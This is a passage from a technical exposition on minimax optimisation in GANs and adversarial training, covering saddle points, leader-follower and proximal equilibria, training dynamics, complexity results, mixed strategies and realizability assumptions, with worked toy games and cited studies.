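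The loss of picture quality is weaker evidence than it looks. Farnia and Ozdaglar expected the pictures at a saddle point to stay as good or improve. But the discriminator at the realizable saddle point is constant, so a generator of noise does as well against it as a generator of faces. Good pictures could survive there only because the generator's gradient is zero.

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained two kinds of GAN on a toy mixture of normal distributions, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured the curvature of each player's loss at the end of training. The generator always ended at a saddle of its own loss surface rather than a local minimum, so it could still have improved against the current discriminator, yet it produced good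 samples. Most of these end points were stable when both players kept learning. The players' losses are exact opposites in only one of the two kinds of GAN, so only part of this evidence concerns strict minimax games.

A two-number game shows how a pair can be stable in training and still fail the freezing test. Let

L(x,y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²,

where the primal player chooses x and the dual player chooses y. The best reply to x is y = x, which leaves x²/2, so the primal player should choose 0. With y frozen at 0, the objective is −x²/2, and the primal player can lower it forever by moving either way. But if both players follow their slopes at the same speed, the pair spirals into (0,0), because y follows x and the term 2xy then pushes x back. This game has no saddle point, and training still finds the minimax solution. Berard and colleagues compare the effect to a ball on a rotating saddle,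 which can stay in the middle if the saddle turns fast enough.

Farnia and Ozdaglar likewise conclude that GANs need a weaker notion of solution. They propose the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator readjust slightly when the generator moves.

### Adversarial training since then

These experiments date from when GANs led image generation. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have since become the dominant method, according to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A diffusion model learns by regression, with no opponent, but it needs many steps to make one image. Adversarial training is now used again, largely to reduce those steps to one or a few, and usually alongside other losses. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) used only a single adversarial objective. Its one-step version of the text-to-image model SDXL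 scored better than the multi-step original on FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones.

GANs trained from scratch are also competitive again. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) report an FID of 1.56 (lower is better) for one-step generation on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29 on the same task, using a one-step method without a discriminator.

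Training can fail to find a saddle point even in a very simple realizable game. Suppose that all the data sit at 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator is ψx. The saddle point is θ = ψ = 0, but from any other starting point, players that follow their gradients in continuous time circle it forever at a constant distance. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that penalizing the discriminator's gradient makes training converge in this game, and also in more general GANs if they start close enough to a solution.

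Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, extend that proof to a loss that scores each generated sample relative to a real one. In their experiment on images of three stacked digits, penalising the slope only at real samples met the theorem's penalty requirement, but training diverged early. Penalising it at generated samples as well stabilised training, and the generator produced all 1,000 digit combinations. They suggest that early in training the networks are too far from a solution for the theorem to apply.

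Both proofs also assume that some generator in the class reproduces the data distribution and that the discriminator paired with it is constant around the data. The 2018 paper leaves the non-realizable case to future work, and Huang and colleagues make the same realizability assumption seven years later.

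## What training can reach when there is no saddle point

The game L(x,y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y² has no saddle point, yet gradient training settles at (0,0), where the primal player's worst case is as small as possible. This point is a solution under several definitions weaker than a saddle point, which differ in how freely the dual player may reply when the primal player moves.

### The primal player commits first

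In a leader-follower solution, or Stackelberg equilibrium, x* minimises the worst case φ(x) = max over y of L(x,y), and y* is a best reply to x*:

L(x*, y) ≤ L(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ of L(x, y′) for every x and y.

The left inequality is the same as for a saddle point. In the right inequality, the dual player may respond to a new x with a new y′, whereas at a saddle point y* stays fixed. For a GAN, the solution is the generator closest to the data, paired with the best discriminator for that generator.

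Such a pair always exists when L is continuous and the sets are compact. Instead of compactness, Jiang and Chen require only that the sets be closed, that the choices x with φ(x) below some level form a nonempty bounded set, and that for each of these x the replies that earn more than some amount also form a bounded set.

Training with small steps can fail to reach a solution even when one exists. Let L = y² − 2xy, with x and y between −1 and 1. The dual player's best reply is always an endpoint, so the worst case for a given x is φ(x) = 1 + 2|x|. The primal player minimizes this at x = 0, where y = −1 and y = 1 are equally good replies. Suppose training starts at this solution, with y = 1. The objective is then 1 − 2x, so the primal player raises x. The dual player would now get a higher payoff at y = −1, but the payoff dips between the two endpoints, and the slope keeps y at 1. Training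 stops at (1,1), where the worst case is 3, the largest for any x.

### Local minimax points

Jin and colleagues therefore define a local minimax point, a solution that depends only on small changes to x and y. The pair (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if y* is a local maximum of L(x*, y) and, for every small enough ε, x* locally minimizes the maximum of L(x, y) over all y within a distance ε of y*.

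Second derivatives usually settle whether a point qualifies. With one variable per player, L near a stationary point at the origin looks like

ax²/2 + bxy + cy²/2

plus a constant. If c is negative, the best reply to x is y = −bx/c, which leaves (a − b²/c)x²/2. The point is a local minimax point if c < 0 and a − b²/c > 0. With more variables, a, b and c become matrices of second derivatives, and the two conditions become negative and positive definiteness.

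A local saddle point requires a ≥ 0 instead. Since c is negative, −b²/c is never negative, so a − b²/c can be positive even when a is negative, provided the interaction between the players is strong enough. In the game −x² + 5xy − y², a = −2, b = 5 and c = −2, so a − b²/c = 10.5. The origin is therefore a local minimax point, although the game has no local saddle point. The same is true of −x²/2 + 2xy − y², where a − b²/c = 1.

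Local minimax points may also fail to exist. The game y² − 2xy has none, because the dual player's only local maxima are at the endpoints, and at each of these maxima the primal player can do better by changing x while y stays fixed. Jin and colleagues prove that a leader-follower solution is also a local minimax point if, for every x, all the dual player's local maxima are global and L is strongly concave near them.

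### Charging the dual player for its reply

The proximal equilibrium of Farnia and Ozdaglar lets the dual player move any distance, at a price. They replace the GAN objective L(G,D) with

L_λ(G,D) = max over D̃ of [ L(G,D̃) − (λ/2)·‖D̃ − D‖² ]

and call a saddle point of L_λ a λ-proximal equilibrium. If λ is 0, replies are free and the definition gives the leader-follower solutions. As λ goes to infinity, the discriminator can no longer move, which brings back the saddle points of L. Every equilibrium for one λ is also an equilibrium for any smaller λ.

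In the game −x²/2 + 2xy − y², suppose the dual player starts at y = 0, with a penalty of λy²/2 for moving to y. After the dual player's best reply to x, the penalized objective is −x²/2 + x²/(1 + λ/2). This is nonnegative for every x exactly when λ ≤ 2, so the origin is a proximal equilibrium for those values of λ and no larger ones.

For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar measure the distance between two discriminators by the average squared difference of their slopes at real samples. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best generator belongs to a proximal equilibrium. The earlier narrow-generator example, in which the data have standard deviation 2 and the generator is limited to 1, can illustrate these conditions. When the transport cost is half the squared distance moved, the theorem requires the set of best discriminators to be convex, which holds here. If the generator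 shifts its output by u, the true transport cost rises by u²/2. The discriminator reflects this rise only if its slope changes by u everywhere, and at λ = 1 the penalty for that change is also u²/2. The two cancel, so the generator gains nothing by shifting, even though this game has no local saddle point.

With the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the theorem also requires every data point to move at least some fixed distance when the data distribution is transported to the generated one. The narrow-generator example violates this condition because the point at 0 does not move, and the theorem's conclusion fails there too. A small shift u gains the generator about 0.40u², while the discriminator's penalized response recovers only about 0.27u³/λ. For any positive λ, a small enough shift therefore benefits the generator, so no proximal equilibrium exists and only the weaker leader-follower solution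 remains.

The experiments are more encouraging. Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated their frozen-discriminator test with λ = 0.1, letting the discriminator readjust for 50 steps each time the generator moved. This time the objective and the images barely changed. Training on L_λ from the start also raised CIFAR-10 Inception scores, which measure image quality and variety, from 2.52 to 4.23 for one Wasserstein GAN and from 5.12 to 5.72 for one spectrally normalised GAN. Proximal training used 20 discriminator steps per generator step and ordinary training used 5, so the extra discriminator training may explain some of the gain.

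### Which problems have an order of play

In adversarial training, one player picks a classifier and the other then picks noise to fool it. Jin and colleagues treat both this and the GAN as games with a fixed order. The demand-curve problem and the problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1 also have a fixed order, because their dual players serve only to write a square or a constraint as a maximum. The goal is to find the primal choice with the smallest worst case, and that choice is still correct when there is a duality gap. But a gap causes errors in an algorithm that plays in the opposite order. For example, an algorithm that fixes a multiplier, minimises fully over x and only then adjusts the multiplier computes the maximin value instead of the minimax value.

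Other problems need a solution that does not depend on which side moves first. When two teams choose their actions without seeing each other's, neither leads, so a stable outcome has to be a saddle point, perhaps in randomised choices. A saddle point is also needed when the dual solution is of interest, such as the multiplier in the x² problem, which measures how sensitive the optimal value is to the constraint.

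### Spirals and cycles

Gradient descent-ascent moves each player a small step along its own slope. On L = xy, whose only saddle point is (0,0), simultaneous steps of size η give

x_new = x − ηy, y_new = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding gives x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step takes the pair further from the saddle point. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps, and a smaller η only slows the spiral. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) point out in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* that giving the players different constant step sizes does not help either.

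Suppose instead that the players alternate, so that the dual player reacts to the updated x:

y_new = y + η·x_new.

Now the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays exactly constant from step to step. For η below 2, the points with a given value form an ellipse around the origin, and the pair moves around this ellipse indefinitely. The pair no longer diverges, but it never converges to the solution.

The earlier GAN whose data are all at 0, with a discriminator ψx, behaves the same way. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* proves that simultaneous gradient steps move away from the solution at every learning rate, unless they start there, with both the original and Wasserstein GAN losses. In its experiments, alternating steps cycled. The discriminator's slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so it pushes the generator past them. The generator's class contains the data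 distribution, so this example shows that realizability does not ensure convergence.

### Stable points that solve nothing

Training can also converge to the wrong place. Return to ax²/2 + bxy + cy²/2, and let the dual player move γ times as fast as the primal player. In continuous time, the origin attracts nearby pairs if

c < a/γ and b² > ac.

Neither condition requires c to be negative, so the dual player may be sitting at a minimum of its own payoff. Consider two games played side by side, with the objectives added together:

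(−x²/2 + 2xy − y²) + (u² + 2uv + v²/2).

The primal player chooses x and u, and the dual player chooses y and v. When both players learn at the same speed, all four numbers converge to 0. But at 0 the dual player would gain by moving v in either direction, so the point is not a local minimax point. If the order of play is reversed, the point still does not qualify, because the primal player would gain by moving x. Jin and colleagues prove that such points exist for any fixed ratio of speeds.

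A faster dual player can make training leave a false solution, as in the second game, where the origin repels pairs once γ exceeds 2. It can also let training reach a true solution. In −x² + 2xy − y²/2, the origin is a local minimax point that repels nearby pairs when the players move at equal speeds but attracts them when γ is above 2. Jin and colleagues show that as γ goes to infinity, the attracting points become exactly the local minimax points, except for stationary points where the dual player's matrix of second derivatives is singular.

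It has been an open problem since 2023 whether a method using only values and slopes can converge only to local minimax points. Hu and Simchi-Levi solve part of it. Their method ties the dual player to a slowly moving anchor, which damps the spirals. At every step it also tries a random nearby reply and adopts it if the payoff rises by more than a shrinking margin. That test would move v away from 0 in the example above. Under two assumptions, they prove that the method converges with probability one to a local minimax point from any starting point that is not already stationary. The first is that the matrix of second derivatives is nonsingular at every stationary point. The second is that at least one local minimax point is "calm", meaning that the dual player's reply never has to be much larger than the primal player's move. The proof allows a finite but possibly very large number of restarts.

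### Friction in adversarial training

The toy demand-curve game g(1 − f) − g²/2 converges. The primal player's error is e = f − 1. In continuous time, e changes at the rate g, and g changes at the rate −e − g. The sum e² + g² changes at the rate −2g², so it falls whenever g is not zero. The pair (e, g) spirals inwards, and its distance from (0, 0) shrinks roughly like exp(−t/2). The term −g²/2 damps the motion, and the game xy has no such term.

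Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, prove that many GANs have this friction near a good solution. They write the objective as E[h(D(X))] + E[h(−D(G(Z)))] with a concave function h, where D = 0 means that a sample is equally likely to be real or generated. The original GAN has h(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t)), and the Wasserstein GAN has h(t) = t. The theorem has four conditions:

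- The generator at the solution reproduces the data distribution, and the discriminator is zero on the data.
- The slope of h at 0 is not zero, and its second derivative there is negative.
- Moving either player's weights away from the solution has an effect that grows at least quadratically, except in directions where every nearby point is also a solution.
- All generators near the solution put their samples in exactly the same region as the data.

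If these conditions hold at the solution and at any other solutions close to it, players that start nearby and follow their gradients in continuous time converge exponentially fast. The payoff has no curvature in the generator's parameters at the solution, because every generator gets the same payoff against a constant discriminator. All the damping comes from the discriminator and reaches the generator through the interaction between the two players.

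A Wasserstein GAN violates the second condition. Nagarajan and Kolter plot a case with data and noise both uniform on [−1, 1], a generator az and a discriminator wx². The Wasserstein version orbits the solution, while the original GAN converges to it. To remedy this, they add a penalty to the generator's objective, equal to κ times the squared norm of the gradient of L with respect to the discriminator's weights. For L = xy, with x as the generator and y as the discriminator, the penalty is κx², so x changes at the rate −y − 2κx, and the −2κx term damps the generator's motion.

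The example with all the data at 0 breaks the fourth condition, because any nearby generator puts its samples away from 0. The friction is proportional to the average, over the data, of the squared derivative of D with respect to its weights. For D = ψx this derivative is x, which is zero at the only data point, so even the original GAN loss provides no friction. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* argues that real images may cause the same problem, because they concentrate near a surface of much lower dimension than the space of all images.

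Nagarajan and Kolter's alternative to the realizability condition is also demanding. The discriminator must be linear in its weights, and at the solution it must be zero on both real and generated samples. The generator's distribution may then differ from the data distribution only in ways that nearby discriminators cannot detect. These conditions exclude the narrow-generator games, where the best discriminator is far from constant. The theorem also assumes that the solution exists and does not cover how training gets near it.

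### How hard the general problem is

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies local solutions, which are pairs at which neither player can gain ε by moving a distance of at most δ. If δ is comparable to the size of the whole set, such a pair may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. If δ is below √(2ε/K), where K bounds how fast the slopes of L can change, a pair always exists, but it may not be a good one. In (x − y)² on [0, 1], the pair x = y = ½ qualifies because the dual player gains only δ² by moving δ, even though y = ½ is its worst reply to x = ½.

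Even pairs that meet these weak requirements are hard to find. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the task is PPAD-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. The class includes computing Nash equilibria of general games, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest problems. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that any method that can only query the function's values and gradients sometimes needs exponentially many queries.

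Minimisation is much easier because the objective measures progress. If the objective is bounded below, training can take only a limited number of steps that each lower it by at least a fixed amount. In a game, one player's move lowers the objective and the other's raises it again, so the same values can recur and the path can form a loop.

The 2020 proof relied on coupled constraints, under which one player's allowed choices depend on the other's. In that proof, x and y had to stay close together. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that such constraints can make the problem PPAD-hard even for a bilinear objective, if the players face different ones. Two networks with separate weights have no coupling, and whether the problem is hard in that case stayed open until 2026.

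Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that finding a local solution is PPAD-hard when each player chooses from a cube and neither player's choice restricts the other's. This was difficult to prove because rewarding one player for imitating its opponent rewards the opponent for moving away. Their construction encodes a hard circuit problem in the players' choices, x and y, and places a second hard problem inside every gate. If all the gates work, a local solution of the game solves the circuit problem. If a gate fails, x and y must be close together at that gate, and the local solution solves the second problem instead.

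Stronger results followed within months. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows, without any unproved assumption about PPAD, that the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when ε shrinks only polynomially. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic objectives with no squared variables, in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently proves PPAD-completeness for quadratics, and leaves open whether a fixed, coarse accuracy is easier to achieve.

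Minimax problems remain somewhat hard even when each player controls a single number. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) show in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that any deterministic method needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case to reach accuracy ε. A result that is a hundred times more accurate therefore takes about ten times as many queries, whereas in convex-concave games the number of queries grows only with the number of digits of accuracy.

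These are worst-case results, and a particular GAN may be far easier. Convergence proofs for very wide networks use structure that the hard objectives lack. If L is concave in the dual player's choice and the constraints are not coupled, the problem can also be solved with a number of queries polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε. A discriminator that is linear in its weights, with a concave h, meets the concavity condition. More generally, Jin and colleagues show that if a routine can approximately solve the dual player's problem for each x, gradient descent on x approaches a stationary point of the worst case φ, up to an error set by the routine's accuracy.

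## Approximate saddle points from averages of networks

In the circle game, adding the missing centre to each player's class creates a saddle point. Similarly, if a class of networks is enlarged until it nearly contains the averages of its members, an approximate saddle point exists. This holds without realizability, meaning that no network in the class has to equal the target function, but each average may require an enormous number of networks.

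### Three things to average

Take two generators, G₁(z) = z − 3 and G₂(z) = z + 3, where z is standard normal noise. A player can combine them in three ways:

- A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over weights. The player tosses a coin and plays either G₁ or G₂.
- The pointwise average of the two functions is the generator G(z) = z. Its samples cluster around 0, where neither G₁ nor G₂ puts many.
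- The mixture of the two output distributions has half its samples around −3 and half around 3.

GAN objectives are linear in the generator's output distribution, so a mixed strategy over generators has the same average payoff against any discriminator as the mixture of their output distributions. Averaging the generators' outputs pointwise gives a different generator, which may be much worse.

The pointwise average is the useful one for a player who chooses a function, such as a discriminator. In the toy game g(1 − f) − g²/2, a dual player who picks g = 1 or g = −1 with equal probability gets −½ on average, while playing the average of the two choices, g = 0, gets 0. Gidel and colleagues therefore use pointwise averages for functions and mixtures for distributions. They note that many different mixed strategies produce the same mixture.

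### Mixed strategies and small mixtures

In 1952 Glicksberg extended von Neumann's theorem to infinite sets of choices. If both players' sets of weights are compact and the payoff is continuous, a saddle point in mixed strategies exists. *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2020) applies this result to GANs. *DUEL* (2026), which sets a Challenger against a Solver in multimodal reasoning, also uses the theorem and argues that weight decay and gradient clipping keep the weights bounded in practice. But the theorem gives each player a distribution over possibly infinitely many networks, and a single trained pair need not be close to a saddle point.

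Sometimes a mixture of very few networks is enough for an approximate saddle point. In the earlier narrow-generator game, where the generator's output is at most half as spread out as the data, one player could gain at least 0.40 by changing its choice at every pair of single choices. If the generator instead uses two shifts, −1.4 and 1.4, equally often, the Wasserstein distance to the data drops from 0.80 to about 0.22. When the discriminator is constant, the generator then can't gain by changing its choice, and the discriminator can gain only about 0.22.

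### From an infinite average to one network

Gidel and colleagues wanted to explain why practitioners succeed with a single generator and discriminator. Their limited-capacity minimax theorem has three steps.

In the first step, each player may choose any average of its networks. The set of these averages, called the convex hull of the class, is convex, and its closure is compact if the original class is. If the objective is convex-concave in the functions or distributions, the game between averages has a value V by Sion's theorem. V may differ from the value of the unrestricted game. In the earlier game where the generator is too wide, averaging does not help and V stays at 0.40.

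The optimal averages may contain infinitely many networks, so the second step replaces them with averages of finitely many. It adapts a sampling argument for games with finitely many options from Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*. A player draws k options at random from their optimal mixed strategy and plays each equally often. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the chance that this sample does worse than the game's value by ε or more against any given reply is at most exp(−2kε²). If the opponent has c replies, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most c·exp(−2kε²). This bound is below 1 once k exceeds ln(c)/(2ε²), so some sample must fall short of the game's value by less than ε against every reply. For ε = 0.1, 691 options are enough for a million replies, and about twice as many are enough for a trillion.

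An opponent who plays networks has infinitely many replies, but similar weights earn similar payoffs. If the payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance in the weights, replies within ε/(2L) of each other differ by at most ε/2. It is then enough to check one reply in each small ball of weights. The number of balls grows exponentially with the opponent's number of weights d, but only its logarithm matters. Gidel and colleagues state the bound on the number of networks K as

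K ≤ (4D²d/ε²)·ln(6RL/ε²),

where D is the most that the player can change the payoff by switching networks and R is the maximum length of the weight vector. With D = 1, d = 1,000, R = L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first factor is 400,000 and the logarithm is about 6.4, so K is about 2.6 million.

The derivation in the appendix has ln(4RL√d/ε) instead, which gives about 2.9 million. Tightening the constants in the same argument reduces this to roughly 740,000, which is still impractical. Halving ε multiplies K by more than four. A steep payoff matters less, since raising L from 1 to a million only about triples K.

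These are all upper bounds, and the narrow-generator game shows how loose they can be. Gidel and colleagues also expect K to be small in practice, and note that a GAN needs only one discriminator if the discriminator class contains the constant ½. This works when mixtures of generators can fool the discriminators. In the too-wide game, a constant discriminator guarantees only 0, well below V = 0.40, although the single discriminator −|x| achieves V exactly.

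The third step builds one network that computes the average. For functions, this is easy with any activation function. The combined network runs the K networks side by side on the same input, multiplies each output by 1/K and adds the results. It has K times as many weights.

Mixtures of distributions are harder, because the same noise has to select a generator and serve as its input. If the noise is a single number z, uniform between 0 and 1, we can divide this interval into K equal pieces, one for each generator. When z lands in piece k, we rescale it from that piece to the full interval and feed the result to generator k. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from one generator to the next, and noise that lands in the short transitions produces wrong samples. With weights up to KR, these errors change the probability of any event by at most 1/R. The construction adds six parameters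 per generator.

### Safe against smaller opponents

Let each small network have s weights, and let V be the value of the game between averages of these networks. If p is large enough, there is a primal network f* with p weights that keeps the payoff at most about V + ε against every small g, and a dual network g* with p weights that keeps it at least about V − ε against every small f. When a player chooses a distribution, the transitions add an error proportional to 1/R.

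The guarantee does not cover opponents as large as f* and g*. A dual network with p weights might exploit f* badly, so the pair need not be an approximate saddle point of the game between networks of size p. Allowing both players larger networks does not solve this problem, because the larger class is not closed under averaging.

Gidel and colleagues defend this kind of limit. They argue that an agent that will play StarCraft against people should withstand opponents with human-like abilities, but need not withstand one that wins by placing units in the exact positions that confuse the agent's vision system. This defence is weaker when the dual player is meant to expose errors in f, as in the demand-curve problem, because a small dual network may miss errors that matter.

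The theorem covers opponents with roughly

s = (ε/2D)·√(p / ln(4RL√p/ε))

weights. With the same constants as before, a network with a million weights is safe only against opponents with about 15 weights. Below about 3,100 weights, s is less than 1 and the theorem is vacuous. Gidel and colleagues give the rough rule that this happens when ε√p < 1. Doubling the size of the opponents takes about four times as many weights. Resisting opponents with 1,000 weights by combining 2.6 million networks of that size would take 2.6 billion.

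The theorem also requires the payoff to be bilinear in the functions or distributions. The opponent's best reply to an average is then always a single network, so the proof only has to check single networks. The Wasserstein GAN meets this requirement, but the original GAN does not because of its logarithms, nor does the demand-curve objective because of its term −g²/2. A player who chooses a distribution must use a ReLU network with one noise input, and each small generator's outputs must lie between 0 and 1. Gidel and colleagues think the ReLU requirement is an artefact of the proof, but they leave open the case of two or more noise inputs, which they expect to be very challenging.

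### Colonel Blotto with two networks

Gidel and colleagues tested whether a single pair of networks can do better than these bounds suggest. In the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. A fixed plan is easy to beat, so a good player has to randomise.

Their version has three battlefields and equal, infinitely divisible armies. To make the payoff differentiable, they replaced winning or losing a battlefield with a smooth function of the difference between the two forces. Each player was a ReLU network with 16 normally distributed noise inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units, or about 1,100 weights. The network turned the noise into a random allocation of soldiers. They trained both networks by gradient descent-ascent with the Adam optimiser, using 40 random seeds. To measure how exploitable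 a player was, they sampled 5,000 of its allocations and used gradient ascent to search for the best single reply.

The gain from that reply and the size of the gradient both fell during training. The learned plans came to avoid both an even split and putting everything on one battlefield, since an opponent can beat either by concentrating on two battlefields.

The experiment suggests that one modest network can represent a useful mixture of plans, though only in one small game. The theorem does not explain this success, because the networks have 16 noise inputs instead of one and, with the constants used above, are too small for the theorem's bound to be informative. The search for a reply may have missed a stronger one, so the measured gain is a lower bound on how exploitable the players were.

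### Arora and colleagues' mixtures of generators

An earlier theorem, specific to GANs, gives a stronger guarantee under a stronger assumption. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a generator can put nearly all of its output at any chosen point. An infinite mixture of such generators can then reproduce any data distribution. This is a form of realizability for mixtures, not for a single network.

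They prove that a uniform mixture of finitely many generators, paired with a discriminator that always outputs ½, is an ε-approximate saddle point. The number of generators grows roughly like p·log(p/ε)/ε², where p is the number of parameters in the discriminator. They then combine the mixture into a single network with one more layer and on the order of p² parameters, ignoring logarithms and the factor 1/ε². A "multi-way selector" in this network picks one generator at random and switches off the rest by sending them large negative inputs. Unlike in Gidel and colleagues' theorem, only the discriminator's size has to be limited, because no generator, however large, can do better against a constant discriminator.

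The generator can reach this approximate saddle point without learning the data distribution. Each generator in the mixture could output one memorised image. Arora and colleagues show that discriminators with p parameters cannot distinguish the full distribution from a sample of about p/ε² images, up to logarithmic factors.

On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five generators and five discriminators raised the Inception score of a standard convolutional GAN from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN five times the usual size reached only 7.34 after a search over 27 settings, so the extra parameters alone probably do not explain the gain. For a Wasserstein GAN, the mixture raised the score only from 3.82 to 4.04. Five networks are far fewer than the theorem calls for, so these results support mixtures as a practical method more than they test the theorem.

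### Training a population of networks

Researchers later tried to find mixed strategies by training. Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, use the fact that the average payoff is bilinear in the players' distributions over weights, whatever the architecture. Their method repeatedly raises the probability of weights that do well against the opponent's current distribution and lowers that of the others. After T rounds, the error of the averaged distributions is of order 1/√T, or 1/T for a refined version with exact derivatives.

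No computer can store a distribution over all the weights of a large network, so the practical version samples weights by noisy gradient steps and summarises each batch by its mean. Averaging weights differs from all three kinds of average above, and the mean of two good settings can be a bad one, as in the earlier two-weight network f = ab. In Hsieh and colleagues' experiments, this version performed as well as or better than standard optimisers, but the convergence proof does not cover it.

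Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead keep a population of networks for each player. Each network follows its gradient against the opponent's whole population, with random noise added. In the limit of a very large population, the noise acts like a bonus for spreading the population out, and the game with this bonus has exactly one saddle point in mixed strategies. If the noise is weak, that point is an approximate saddle point of the original game. They prove that if training converges, it converges to this point, but they don't prove that it converges.

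Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, show that it can fail to converge. Their players choose single numbers, with payoff

L(x,y) = αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12.

When α is at least 1, this game has no saddle point in pure strategies, but it has one in mixed strategies, where each player picks √3 or −√3 with equal probability. Both averages are then zero, so the term αxy drops out and ±√3 are the best choices for both players. But if α is large, the noise is weak, and each population starts as a tight clump on a certain cycle, the two population averages circle the origin forever at a distance of about 2. The motion keeps pulling each clump back together, so neither population splits into the two groups that the saddle point requires.

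Populations that start close enough to the saddle point converge to it. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, Shin et al., 2026) proves that this convergence is exponentially fast for infinite populations with bounded choices. A finite population of N also approaches the saddle point, up to an error that shrinks as N grows, and stays close for a time exponential in N. *Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (An and Wang, 2026) shows that with unbounded choices, the error may shrink only polynomially in time if the saddle-point distributions have heavy tails.

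Changing the training rule can remove the need for a good initialization. *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games* (2022) proves convergence when one population is trained sufficiently faster than the other. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) obtains exponential convergence by updating each population with a running average of past gradients that gives older gradients less weight.

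## What realizability means and what it guarantees

Averaging brings the players close to a saddle point, but the known bounds may require millions of networks. Many convergence proofs for a single pair of networks instead assume realizability, meaning that the restricted function classes already contain the solution. For instance, Zhu and colleagues assume that both functions in their saddle point belong to a class of infinitely wide two-layer networks, because otherwise the game between the networks may have no saddle point. Realizability assumptions differ in which functions the classes must contain and in what they guarantee.

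### Four assumptions

Let F be the primal player's restricted function class and G the dual player's. Let (f*, g*) be a saddle point of the game in which both players may choose any function, where f* is the function we want to learn.

- Realizability of the primal target: F contains f*.
- Saddle-point realizability: F contains f* and G contains g*.
- Closedness: for every f in F, G contains the dual player's best reply to f.
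- Approximate realizability: F and G contain functions within some error ε of f* and g*. Closedness has an approximate version too.

In the demand-curve objective, f* is the true demand curve and g* is the zero function. Almost any network can output zero, so saddle-point realizability requires little more than the realizability of f*. Closedness requires much more, because G must contain the best reply to every f in F, and the best reply to a wrong curve is its average error at each value of Z. Statistical proofs for such equations still often rely on closedness.

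Enlarging a class cannot break realizability, but it can break closedness. In the toy game g(1 − f) − g²/2, the classes F = {1} and G = {0} are closed because the best reply to f = 1 is g = 0. Adding f = 0 to F breaks closedness because the best reply to it is g = 1, which is not in G. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where a richer class can violate closedness more severely.

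### A saddle point survives in smaller classes

By definition, the saddle point of the unrestricted game satisfies

L(f*, g) ≤ L(f*, g*) ≤ L(f, g*) for every f and g.

If F contains f* and G contains g*, the same inequalities hold for every f in F and g in G, because F and G are subsets of the function classes in the unrestricted game. So (f*, g*) is also a saddle point of the restricted game, and the two games have the same value. Zhan and colleagues call this the invariance of saddle points.

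The proof needs no convexity, compactness or continuity, so it applies to networks even though Sion's theorem does not. Any weights that compute f* and g* form a saddle point of the game in the weights, even though L is neither convex nor concave in them.

Both players must be able to choose their half of the full game's saddle point. In the circle game, if the primal player can use the whole disc but the dual player can use only the edge, the primal player can choose its half, the centre. The gap is still 1, however, and the restricted game has no saddle point.

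### Existence and correctness are separate

The toy game g(1 − f) − g²/2 has its saddle point at f = 1, g = 0. Different restrictions on the two players give the following results.

| Primal class F | Dual class G | Saddle points | Minimax choice of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | all numbers | (½, ½) | ½ |
| {0, 2} | all numbers | none, gap ½ | 0 or 2 |
| {0, 1, 2} | all numbers | (1, 0) | 1 |
| {0, 1, 2} | {−1, 1} | none, gap 1 | 1 |
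| {0, 1, 2} | {0} | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) | 0, 1 or 2 |
| {0, 1, 2} | {−1, 0, 1} | (1, 0) | 1 |

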